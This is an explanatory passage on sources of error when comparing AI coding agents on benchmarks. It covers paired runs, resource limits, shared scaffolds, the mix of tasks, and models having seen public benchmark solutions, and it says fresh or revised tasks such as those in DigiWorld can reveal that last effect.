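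Running both agents on the same machines, at the same time and in a random order removes most differences of this kind. It also guards against slow periods at the model's provider. Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, though it didn't measure the effect. Identical limits still affect agents differently, because some need more memory or time than others. When Anthropic repeated its experiment with other Claude models, looser limits helped them all by different amounts.

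Using one scaffold for every model has the same weakness. It removes differences between scaffolds, but the shared scaffold can still favour one model over another, as OpenCode's 8-point deficit with one model and 14-point lead with another show. If a company will use each model with a particular scaffold, it can compare those complete agents, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what it wants to measure.

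Pairing does not make the mix of tasks more representative. If agent A is better at database code and agent B at plotting code, a database-heavy benchmark will consistently favour A, even though both agents run the same tasks.

The error from available solutions is the least likely to cancel out when models are compared, because models differ in their training data and in how readily they search for an answer. Newer models may have seen more of a public benchmark's solutions, which would make progress between generations look larger than it is. Rerunning the agents on the same tasks would reproduce that advantage, but testing them on new tasks, or on new versions of the old ones as in DigiWorld, can reveal it.
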